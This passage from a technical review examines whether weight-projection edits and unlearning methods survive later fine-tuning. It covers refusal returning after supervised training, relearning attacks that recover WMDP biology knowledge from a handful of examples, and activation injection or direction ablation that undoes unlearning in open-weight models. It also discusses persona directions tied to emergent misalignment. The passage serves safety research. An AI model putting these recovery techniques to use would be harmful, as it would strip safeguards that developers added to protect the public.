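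The averages fit this explanation better than the individual models do. The three Llama models kept the brevity edit in full after supervised training. SOLAR lost all of it, with answers going from 72 tokens back to 128. Qwen3 lost most of it, but its answers were so short before the edit that this amounts to about 10 tokens. SOLAR and Qwen3 also lost most of the refusal edit, so something about the model seems to matter as well as the data. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the share of refusals in the training data, which would have tested the explanation directly.

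The experiment does not show that reinforcement learning is less likely to undo an edit. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the researchers decline to compare them. Part of the difference in results may be that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, and a model that refuses 6% of harmful requests rarely produces a refusal.

### What happened to the edited weights

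The obvious explanation for the returning refusals would be that training put back what the edit took out. Glass and colleagues checked this in the output matrices of attention and of the MLPs, where they had made the edit. Their first measure, the recovery ratio, compares how strongly a matrix writes along d at three stages:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The measure is 0 if training leaves the strength where the edit put it and 1 if the strength returns to its original value. It averaged 0.004 over all 20 runs and 0.010 over the runs where supervised training brought refusal back, and no run reached 0.02.

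A matrix could regain strength along d without regaining its old behavior, so they also measured the reversal fraction. Let E = W_edited − W_original be the change made by the edit and U = W_trained − W_edited the change made by training. Then

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. A value of 1 means that training canceled the whole edit. The average was 0.09% and the maximum 0.79%. The maximum came from SOLAR after supervised training, which was also the run where refusal recovered most. Across all runs, though, the recovery of behavior had no significant correlation with the recovery ratio.

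For a complete projection, the two measures are closely related. Write p = dᵀW_original for the row that the edit destroyed and q = dᵀU for the row that training put in its place. The edited matrix has no component along d, so for a single matrix the formulas reduce to

ρ = ‖q‖ / ‖p‖ and reversal = (q · p) / ‖p‖² = ρ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two rows. In the six runs with a complete projection (three Llama models, two kinds of training), the mean cosine was 0.071, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees. So training wrote only a little along d, and it did so in response to almost entirely different inputs from before.

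Training did change the matrices along d, by an average of 1.2% relative to what the original matrices wrote, compared with 0.55% along random directions. Supervised training of the refusal-edited models produced a 2.1% change along d, three times as much as reinforcement learning did.

### How behavior can return around an edit

Projection does not constrain later training. Suppose the layer receives z during training and adds W′z to the residual stream, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that addition, that is, how the loss changes as each coordinate of the output changes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W′ is gzᵀ. A step of size η therefore changes the matrix by −ηgzᵀ, and the part of this change along d is

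dᵀ(−ηgzᵀ) = −c zᵀ, where c = η dᵀg

One fine-tuning step makes the matrix write along d again, unless dᵀg is zero. But the new row is a multiple of the current input z and has no particular connection to the old row p.

In the earlier example, d = (0.6, 0.8) and projection reduced dᵀW from (3, 2) to (0, 0). We now apply one training step with z = (2, −3) and c = 0.01.

- The new row is −0.01 · (2, −3) = (−0.02, 0.03).
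- Its length is 0.01 · √13, and the old row has length √13, so the recovery ratio is 0.01.
- The reversal is (−0.02 · 3 + 0.03 · 2) / 13 = 0.
- For the input (2, −3), the original matrix wrote 3 · 2 + 2 · (−3) = 0 along d. The trained one writes −0.02 · 2 + 0.03 · (−3) = −0.13.
- For the input (3, 2), the original matrix wrote 13 along d. The trained one writes −0.02 · 3 + 0.03 · 2 = 0.

The edit is 99% intact by the first measure and fully intact by the second, but an input that never had a component along d now has one. The component's sign depends on the loss. If writing more of d lowers the loss, which may happen when the training answer is a refusal, c is negative and the component is +0.13.

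Over many steps of plain gradient descent, the new row becomes a weighted sum of all the inputs the layer received. This is only approximately true for common optimizers, which rescale each entry. The sum points toward the old row only if the training inputs resemble it. Two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.071 is about what one would expect.

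This is one possible route, and Glass and colleagues did not identify the actual one. The example suggests that it may not be enough by itself, because the new component of 0.13 is 1% of the 13 that the original matrix wrote for an input of the same length. For this route to restore refusal, the model's inputs on harmful requests would have to match the new row much better than they matched the old one, or later layers would have to become more sensitive to d. Refusal could also return along other directions, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several that influence it, or through matrices whose changes Glass and colleagues did not measure, such as the query, key and value matrices of attention.

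Projecting d out again after the training could narrow this down. If the model still refused, its refusals would no longer depend on d, and a developer couldn't restore a weakened edit just by projecting out the old direction again. Glass and colleagues expect this result but did not run the test.

### Earlier evidence of relearning

The idea that a network can rebuild a lost function elsewhere predates weight projection. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) worked with small models trained to find names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked the neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

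Pruning cut the score of DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, from 0.94 to 0.03 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), and retraining brought it back to 0.92 after two passes through the data. The share of neurons that responded strongly to place names was highest in the last layer before the pruning and in a middle layer afterwards. The neurons that took over the concept had tended to respond to related words already. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

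Random pruning did more damage to DistilGPT2 than pruning its supposed place-name neurons. Pruning the neurons most associated with place names lowered the score only from 0.43 to 0.39, while pruning the same number at random lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22. The model recovered from both, but the retraining data were full of place names, so it was trained directly on the skill it had lost. Lo and colleagues showed that a function can move to other neurons, but not that unrelated training will move it there.

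In very small networks, by contrast, recovery can directly reverse the weight changes made by the erasure. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognize when all the variables in at least one of several groups were true. Each group stood for a concept that the researchers could read directly from the weights. They erased one group, using several methods, and then trained the network only on the others. The network recognized the erased group again in 83% of runs when they had subtracted a weight change that strengthened it, and in 46% when they had trained the network to do badly on it.

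For the subtraction method, on average at least 96% of the length of the recovery change ran parallel to the erasure, even with unrelated training data. The vectors compared had only one entry for each variable in the group, so they would overlap somewhat by chance, but far less than this.

The two results need not conflict. Kodama and colleagues erased concepts through training that changed the weights only slightly and left the network's structure almost intact. Their concepts also shared neurons, so improving the remaining concepts could pull the shared weights back toward their old values. A third method, which trained a new network on permitted data only, left little of the old structure, and the erased concept returned only when they trained the network on that concept alone. Projection of a large model might fall anywhere between these cases, so other edits may not show the near-perpendicular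 recovery that Glass and colleagues measured in their models.

### From refusal to harmful behavior

The gradient argument applies to any direction, so fine-tuning can also make the projected matrix write along a toxicity direction again, and the harmful behavior could return as refusal did. Checking the weights is not enough to rule this out, because a developer could find the edit nearly intact and still have a model that behaves as it did before the edit.

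Whether fine-tuning would also bring back harmful content can only be inferred. Refusal returned under two conditions that may not hold for harmful content. First, the training data contained examples of refusal, whereas a customer-service dataset would normally contain no insults or weapons chemistry. Second, the edited models could presumably still write a refusal, so training only had to make them do so more often. If an edit had destroyed a body of facts, ordinary data could not restore them.

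Unlearning often seems to leave the facts in the model, however. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, describes models that regained some unlearned biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general text. Its own tests use training data that do not contain the answers to the test questions. Even unrelated text had some effect, and text closer to the erased subject had a larger one. Those models lost the knowledge through unlearning rather than projection, but the result weakens the assumption that harmless data can't restore harmful content.

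Fine-tuning can also weaken edits to single facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits? (2025)* compared the internal activations of edited models before and after fine-tuning. The edits mainly changed activations from the edited layer onward, while fine-tuning shifted them across a broader range of layers and could override the edit's effect. This may make localized edits vulnerable even to fine-tuning that isn't meant to undo them. But replacing a fact differs from deleting a direction, so we can't infer from this result how fast a behavior would return after being projected out.

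### Projection held in force during training

The edits described so far are made once and do not constrain later training. A developer who controls the training can instead apply the projection to the activations at every training step. If the stream passes through x′ = x − d(dᵀx) immediately after a layer writes to it, the gradient that reaches the layer is g − d(dᵀg), whose component along d is dᵀg − dᵀg = 0. The c in the earlier formula is then zero, so no step trains the layer to write along d.

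Models trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found directions in GPT-4o that are associated with misaligned characters and that raise or lower this behavior. They also found that training on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, so further training can reverse it quickly.

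Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code with LoRA, after which 4.75% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they projected out the persona direction in a band of late layers throughout training and removed the projection before testing, the figure was 1.6%. Projecting out a random direction instead left it at 4.4%. The model trained with the persona direction projected out still learned much of the narrow task of writing insecure code. Of its usable code, 8.0% was insecure, compared with 10.4% in the random control. Each condition had only one training run.

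*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a stronger result with Qwen2.5 14B, also using LoRA. Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted persona directions by having the model read identical text while telling it that the author was either reckless or careful. Projecting out four of these directions at each of three layers during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%.

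A major drawback was that the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, and a score for how well it followed the narrow training fell from 0.90 to 0.00. That score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the experiment can't show whether the projection removed misalignment in particular or the model's ability to play any bad character. Both studies also projected at only some layers. The gradient argument is exact only where the projection directly follows the write, since layers in between can still respond to d.

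Nadaf also tried to protect the weights instead of the activations, by removing the persona directions from each update to the matrices that write to the stream. With this filter, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. Blocking updates along a direction is evidently not enough to keep the behavior away, which fits the refusal results. But the comparison is limited because Nadaf's model had not gone through a projection first. Its matrices still wrote along the persona directions, and training could change how much they wrote by changing their inputs.

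Interventions after the harmful training were less effective. Projecting the directions out of the trained model's activations removed about 36% of the misalignment, and one-off edits to its weights did not remove the disposition. After one such edit, Nadaf extracted the persona directions again and found about 97% of them inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. But Nadaf tried only one way of turning the directions into weight edits, and judged these edits by the probabilities the model gave to prewritten answers rather than by sampling new ones.

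There is less evidence about full fine-tuning. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32B model, full fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost no misalignment (0.3%), too little to test whether projection prevents it. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced 21.4%, but they applied the projection only after training, while the model ran. Projecting out the direction lowered the rate to 9.8%, while projecting out a random direction left it unchanged. This is evidence that the direction accounted for about half of the misalignment, but it doesn't show whether projection during training would have prevented it.

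A similar-looking intervention increased misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of the persona direction from a 7B model's activations during full fine-tuning on the medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from 24% to 50% on average over three training runs. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

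Their explanation is that training compensated for the subtraction. If a fixed amount s of d is subtracted from the stream during training, a layer can learn to add s back, which restores the activations useful for the harmful task. The extra s remains when the subtraction stops. Projection prevents this compensation, because later layers receive the same activation no matter how much of d a layer adds before the projection. Neither study applied projection during full fine-tuning on the medical advice, where subtraction backfired.

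## Fine-tuning aimed at the removed knowledge

A relearning attack is an attempt to restore removed knowledge with a short fine-tuning run on data about the same subject. If a model can discuss uranium again after training on articles about uranium, the edit may have failed to remove the knowledge from the weights, or it may have succeeded and the articles taught the model again.

### A test for hidden knowledge

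Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separate the two cases by training on some of the removed facts and asking about others. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

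I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been different, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the test looks for evidence of leftover information.

1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, and split them at random into a training part T and a test part V.
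2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone.
4. Ask it about V.

The facts in V cannot be inferred from those in T, so training on T cannot teach the model the answers to V. If accuracy on V returns, the information was still in the weights, and the training undid whatever kept the model from using it.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B on facts it had learned in pretraining. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU questions with little in common, and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They compared RMU with two other unlearning methods. One raises the model's loss on the facts to be forgotten while lowering it on text to be kept, and the other trains the model on wrong answers. They used plain text to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model. They considered only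 runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material.

They then computed

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate is slightly too high as a measure of surviving knowledge, because guessing among four options earns 25%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. That is 45.4 of the original 55 points above guessing, or 83%, so most of the knowledge would still be there.

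Stronger unlearning did not stop retraining from recovering the facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical years until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, but accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after retraining. So the need to preserve other knowledge does not explain why RMU failed to remove these facts.

To check that the test detects hidden facts, they also built a model that certainly contained them. They trained the first half of its layers on invented birthdays until the model answered 98% correctly, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on part of them raised it to 83%. This is about the same as the model's accuracy on the birthdays it was supposed to keep, which had dropped to 82%.

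A high score on V is strong evidence that facts survived, but a low one doesn't prove they are gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding or toxic writing, because examples of a skill are not independent of each other, and a model could learn the skill from T and then show it on V. The test therefore can't be used to distinguish recovery from new learning after an edit that removes a toxicity direction.

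### The comparison with a model that never knew

Researchers can test whether the fine-tuning data teach the answers by using the same data to fine-tune a model that never learned the facts. This model's score measures what the fine-tuning itself contributes, and only the amount by which the unlearned model exceeds that score is evidence of hidden knowledge. For a real subject, the comparison requires training a model from scratch on data without that subject, which is expensive. For invented facts, researchers can use the original model from before it was taught them.

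Deeb and Roger made this comparison with randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above guessing. They then trained the model on all the birthdays and used three methods to unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model answered almost every question correctly, a recovery rate of 35% would mean a score of about 35%, close to that of the model that had never seen the birthdays. By this measure, those two methods came close to removing the birthdays.

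The same two methods had failed on facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. They had only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason to distrust unlearning benchmarks built on invented facts. Such benchmarks may make a method look more durable than it would be on hazardous knowledge.

Without this comparison, the speed of relearning is also hard to interpret. Testers often count the training steps or examples needed to restore accuracy, but no fixed number distinguishes a model that still stored a suppressed fact from one that learned it quickly. Kodama and colleagues could make the full comparison for their small networks because they also trained new networks on only the permitted data.

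### Relearning after PISCES

Gur-Arieh and colleagues adapted the test for PISCES, which edits a subject's features out of the MLP weights. They used running text about the subject, taken from Wikipedia and from articles written by a language model, instead of a list of independent facts. They deleted sentences that resembled an answer to a test question or from which a question-answering model could extract one. A manual check of 5% of the remaining paragraphs found no leaked answers.

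The table gives accuracy on the erased subject as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy, averaged over eleven subjects. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are methods for editing individual facts, and ELM trains a low-rank update to the weights.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, before relearning | Gemma 2 2B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before relearning | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 65.4 |
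| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 103.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 102.3 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 100.8 |

On Llama, RMU and PISCES looked equally good before the attack, but PISCES was 28 points better after relearning. Even so, relearning restored 43% of the accuracy PISCES had removed from Gemma and 63% of the accuracy it had removed from Llama.

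Several scores exceed 100% because the baseline is the unedited model without any extra training. The relearning text may have improved the answers a little even where nothing was hidden. Dividing by the score of an unedited model after the same training, as Deeb and Roger did, would correct for this. That would probably lower all the figures somewhat, but the order of the methods would stay the same because every score would be divided by the same number.

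Subjects that PISCES erased well did not always stay erased. On Gemma, accuracy on golf fell to 3.8% of its original level after the edit and rose to 76.9% after relearning, while baseball went from 13.6% to 77.2%. Uranium was one of the least thoroughly erased subjects, at 36.8%, but rose only to 42.1%. Gambling and cannabis stayed below 30% after relearning. These are single subjects with 50 questions each, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't explain the differences, but the results suggest that accuracy right after an edit is a poor predictor of whether the erasure will survive relearning.

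### Damage that looks like resistance

On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did (52.1% for MEMIT and 51.5% for PISCES). But MEMIT badly damaged the model, which kept about half of its score for coherent answers to everyday instructions and 56.9% of its original accuracy on MMLU, compared with 97.2% for PISCES. A model this damaged will fail questions about Harry Potter whether or not the facts are still in its weights.

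The Llama results support this reading. On Llama, MEMIT preserved 92.8% of MMLU accuracy, and relearning fully restored the erased knowledge. The evidence is limited because the two models differ in other ways and the margin of error on MEMIT's Gemma score is 15.5 points.

Damage to the model does not reliably prevent recovery either. AlphaEdit reduced Gemma's MMLU accuracy as much as MEMIT did, but relearning still restored 79.5% of the original accuracy on the erased subject. The extreme RMU run on historical years is another example.

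A low score after relearning is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the model's general ability. A second check is whether the edited model learns unrelated new facts as quickly as the original does. If it doesn't, its resistance to relearning may come from a reduced ability to learn anything new.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this tradeoff is typical. The six unlearning methods tested, including RMU, tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to do too much damage, with only a narrow and unstable range in between.

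### Embeddings as a route back

PISCES and RMU leave the token embeddings unchanged, so "Hogwarts" still enters the residual stream with whatever its embedding shares with those of "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort". The later layers no longer respond to this shared part as they did, but fine-tuning can build a new response to it.

The gradient formula from the previous section suggests why this could make relearning efficient. When a matrix receives the vector x during a training step, the step changes the matrix by −ηgxᵀ and its output for another input y by −ηg(xᵀy). The larger the dot product xᵀy, the more the training on one word affects another. Suppose the embeddings of two words are x = 3s + 4u and y = 3s + 4w, where s, u and w are perpendicular directions of length one and s represents the subject. Then xᵀy = 9. If an edit removes the component along s from both, the dot product is 0,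 and training on the first word no longer affects the second through this matrix. In a real model, attention soon mixes in information from other words, so this would hold only approximately, and nobody has shown that relearning works this way.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* tested the practical prediction by adding EMBER, its edit of the embeddings, to other methods. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions for five subjects, averaged over five repetitions of the whole procedure. Guessing would give 25%. The scores are raw, so they aren't comparable with the PISCES percentages above. CRISP trains the model to suppress features found with a sparse autoencoder.

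| Edit | Gemma 2 2B, before relearning | Gemma 2 2B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before relearning | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 52.1 | 57.4 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| SNMF | 48.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
| SNMF and EMBER | 40.1 | 47.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| CRISP | 39.4 | 62.6 | 32.6 | 74.2 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9 | 47.5 | 26.1 | 50.2 |
| RMU | 44.8 | 58.9 | 23.0 | 67.9 |
| RMU and EMBER | 31.8 | 51.8 | 22.7 | 44.8 |

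RMU on Llama gives the clearest evidence that embeddings matter specifically for relearning. Accuracy before the attack was slightly below chance both with and without EMBER, but after the attack the two models differed by 23 points.

SNMF, the edit closest to strict projection, regained only 6 points on Gemma and 9 on Llama, partly because it had left more knowledge in place, so there was less to regain. Accuracy after the attack is a fairer measure, and it was 14 points lower on Llama and 5 points lower on Gemma with SNMF alone than with RMU alone. When EMBER is added to both, the difference shrinks to 4 or 5 points, about the size of the variation between repetitions. EMBER therefore seems to account for much of the robustness, whichever method edits the MLPs.

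The study's headline figure, a reduction of up to 50% in regained accuracy, compares SNMF plus EMBER with a different method, RMU, used alone. Over all 18 subjects, Llama scored 35% after relearning with the first and 70% with the second. The benefit is smaller when EMBER is added to the same method. In the table, this lowers Llama's accuracy after relearning by about a third for RMU and CRISP and by a quarter for SNMF.

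*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* reports that recovery had leveled off by the end of the relearning run for RMU and CRISP, but doesn't report the same for SNMF, so longer training might restore more of the knowledge removed with SNMF. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to choose the next one, but EMBER edits only the input copy, so the original embeddings remain in the edited model. Ordinary relearning showed no sign of using them, but a knowledgeable attacker might use them.

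None of these tests used strict projection throughout, and even SNMF only approximates it.

### Recovery from a few examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that relearning can require little data. The researchers compared three versions of Zephyr 7B. The first was a model that its developers had unlearned with RMU. The researchers trained the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), which teaches a model to give the unwanted answers less often. They trained the third with DPO to refuse the hazardous questions, as an example of ordinary safety training.

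The unprotected model answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The table shows the percentage for each of the three protected versions. The retain set here is material the model was supposed to keep, and by design it does not overlap with the forget set.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After training on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
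| After training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions recovered completely. Ten harmless examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. Łucki and colleagues concluded that these unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, much as safety training does. NPO resisted recovery best, but it had also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU had lowered it by only one point.

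In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) reached a similar conclusion about RMU and another training-based method, LLMU. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the models' pre-unlearning performance.

A newer study compares unlearning methods that resemble projection more closely. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained models so that their activations on hazardous text moved to a chosen target while their activations on other text stayed the same. For an activation x and a direction d of length one, the two targets were

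- addition: x + c·d
- ablation: x − c·d(dᵀx)

With c = 1, the ablation target is the projected activation. The researchers used much larger values, such as 50, which reverse the component along d and enlarge it. The directions represented general concepts such as truthfulness or sentiment, not dangerous biology. The method therefore trains the model toward an exaggerated projection of an unrelated concept, which is a different operation from projecting hazardous knowledge out of the weights.

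With the truthfulness direction, addition lowered Zephyr's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 28.2% and its MMLU accuracy from 58.4% to 54.9%. Ablation, which trains the model toward an activation with the direction removed, lowered WMDP accuracy less, to 32.9%, and MMLU accuracy more, to 52.0%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Ablating a random direction had little effect on Zephyr, which still scored 50.2% on WMDP, as expected if a random direction is almost perpendicular to anything the model uses. Dang and colleagues say that both approaches may fall short of true erasure and that neither is robust to attempts to recover the knowledge, including relearning.

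### Why harmless data can work

*BLUR* had found that fine-tuning on harmless text restored more of the erased knowledge when the text was closer to the erased subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated its experiments in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and traced much of that pattern to the experiments' design. The datasets differed in size, so a pass through a larger one involved more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and compared peak recovery, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

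They propose that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. To measure form, they count the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer text)

In the repeated *BLUR* experiments, the similarity scores were all low and close together, so they provide little evidence either way. Yoon and colleagues designed a second experiment to separate form from topic. They took a version of Llama 2 7B that had been taught facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. The target questions were about the ten authors' full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten, such as where they were born. The second used the same wording as the target questions, but for authors outside the ten. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the first set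 and 0.45 for the second.

Fine-tuning on the second set restored more under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, even though such questions can contain those names. Fine-tuning on the identically worded questions about other authors brought the names back within a few steps.

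Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the standard phrasing of an answer. An answer such as "The full name of the author is ..." consists of a template and a name, and its probability is a product:

P(answer) = P(template) · P(name, given the template)

Suppose the template has a probability of 0.9 at first, and the name has a probability of 0.9 given the template, so the full answer has a probability of 0.81. If unlearning lowers the template's probability to 0.001 but the name's only to 0.5, the answer's probability drops to 0.0005 and the name seems forgotten. Training on other authors' names can then bring the template back to 0.9, which raises the answer's probability to 0.45, although no training example contained the name. These numbers are invented, but Yoon and colleagues did find that, as unlearning went on, the model's loss rose more on the words of the template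 than on the names.

The explanation also suggests paraphrasing the questions in the forget set as a remedy, so that no single template dominates. With paraphrased questions, the losses on templates and names rose about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning, relearning no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

This experiment used invented facts taught by fine-tuning, the kind that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Questions about full names are also unusually uniform. Knowledge of chemistry appears in many kinds of sentences, so if it seemed to have been removed, the suppression of a template would probably be a smaller part of the reason.

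Yoon and colleagues also found that LoRA restored the names faster and more completely than full-parameter fine-tuning. If this holds for projected models, Glass and colleagues' full-parameter experiments may understate how much refusal an attacker, or a developer repairing the model, could restore.

Refusals nearly follow a template, which may help explain why so few of them in the training data could restore much of the behavior after projection. Projection had removed the usual trigger for the standard opening, and the training data contained that opening. But projection doesn't train the model to make particular words less likely, so the explanation carries over only partly, and nobody has yet tested it on a projected model.

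## Restoring behavior by intervening on activations

Anyone who runs an open model can add vectors to its activations without changing its weights. Arditi and colleagues made unedited chat models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal vector at a single layer. The same method might restore a behavior after its direction has been projected out of the weights, depending on how the edited layers process a component they can no longer produce.

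### What happens to an injected component

The answer below is a derivation from the formulas, not an experimental result. Suppose write-side projection covers every part of the model that writes to the residual stream. Each layer then adds W′z for some vector z, and since dᵀW′ = 0,

dᵀx_next = dᵀx + dᵀW′z = dᵀx

The component along d therefore keeps the same value from layer to layer. In normal use it is zero, because the edit also covers the embeddings. If someone adds c·d to the stream at one layer, the component becomes c and stays c at every later layer. The injection may change z by changing what the later layers compute, but the equation holds for any z.

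Projection at run time would instead delete the injected component at the next step. Arditi and colleagues proved that projecting at run time is equivalent to projecting the weights, but an injection violates the assumption behind their proof, so the two edits give the same outputs in normal use but differ under attack.

We can check this with the earlier example, where d = (0.6, 0.8) and W′ has rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). Let the stream hold x = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d.

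- Adding 5d = (3, 4) changes the stream to (3.8, 3.4), whose component along d is 5.
- For z = (0, 1), the edited layer adds (0.8, −0.6). The stream becomes (4.6, 2.8), and its component along d is still 5.
- The original matrix would have added (2, 1), which would have raised the component to 7.
- A run-time projection after the edited layer would leave (1.6, −1.2), whose component along d is 0.

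The original layer strengthens the component here but would weaken it for other inputs. An edited layer can do neither, so a fully projected model might be more sensitive to an injection along d than the original model was.

Run-time projection protects a model only while the defender runs the model, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave the projection out. The weight edit is part of the downloaded weights, but it doesn't block injections. It also doesn't hide d, because d is the only direction that none of the edited matrices write to.

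### How later layers respond

An injected component affects the output only if a later matrix reads it. Write-side projection leaves the reading matrices unchanged, so a matrix W that receives x + c·d outputs Wx + c·Wd. If W is the original example matrix, Wd = (2.2, 2.6), and injecting 5d changes the output by (11, 13). The model's last matrix, which turns the stream into next-token scores, also reads d, so an injection can raise the scores of certain tokens even if no layer in between uses it.

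Read-side projection removes this response, because W_read d = 0. If it covers every reader, including the last matrix, an injection along d has no effect except through normalization. But an attacker can inject a different vector. Let e be a vector of length one whose cosine similarity with d is r. Then

e = r·d + √(1 − r²)·u

where u is perpendicular to d. Read-side projection blocks the first term and lets the second through. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, so blocking one would leave 80 to 92% of the length of another. If the remainder also affects the behavior, the injection can still work.

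A constant injection restores less than the edit removed, because it adds the same amount to every input. An unedited chat model has a large component along the refusal direction for harmful requests and a small one for harmless requests. When the refusal direction was added on every input, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Affecting every input this way would be a serious flaw for a developer trying to repair an abliterated model, but it may not matter to an attacker who wants toxic text. A single vector also can't supply the answers to many different factual questions. At most, it can get the model to use facts still stored in its weights.

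The derivation also depends on some simplifications. Most models rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so if the stream doubles in length, each layer receives half as much of an injected component of fixed size. Architectures that normalize a layer's output after the write matrix can write along d again, as explained earlier. An overlooked bias term b shifts the component along d by dᵀb on every input. After partial projection, or an edit such as ProFS that covers only some matrices, later layers can still strengthen or weaken an injection.

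A direct test would be to add the removed direction back to the activations at one layer of a fully projected model, then measure the activations' component along that direction at each later layer, as well as the model's behavior.

### Removing what unlearning added

The experiments on unlearned models mostly used the opposite intervention, removing a direction from the activations. This is suited to attacking methods like RMU that push activations toward a random vector. Suppose unlearning changes an activation from x to x + s·u, where u is a random direction. Projecting out u gives x − u(uᵀx), which is close to x because a random direction is almost perpendicular to x. The same attack would do nothing against strict projection, because the edited activations have no component along d left to remove.

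In 2024, Łucki and colleagues ran the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr 7B on hazardous questions and computed the average difference between their activations at each layer. They then removed the direction of that difference from each layer's activations while the unlearned model ran. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and on MMLU. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU.

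| Training method | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 46.7 |

The attack completely undid RMU, even when it removed the directions only at the three layers RMU had targeted. The NPO model regained 45% of its lost accuracy. NPO may have removed more of the knowledge than RMU did, but the attack also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score by 6.5 points, so damage from the attack may explain some of the shortfall.

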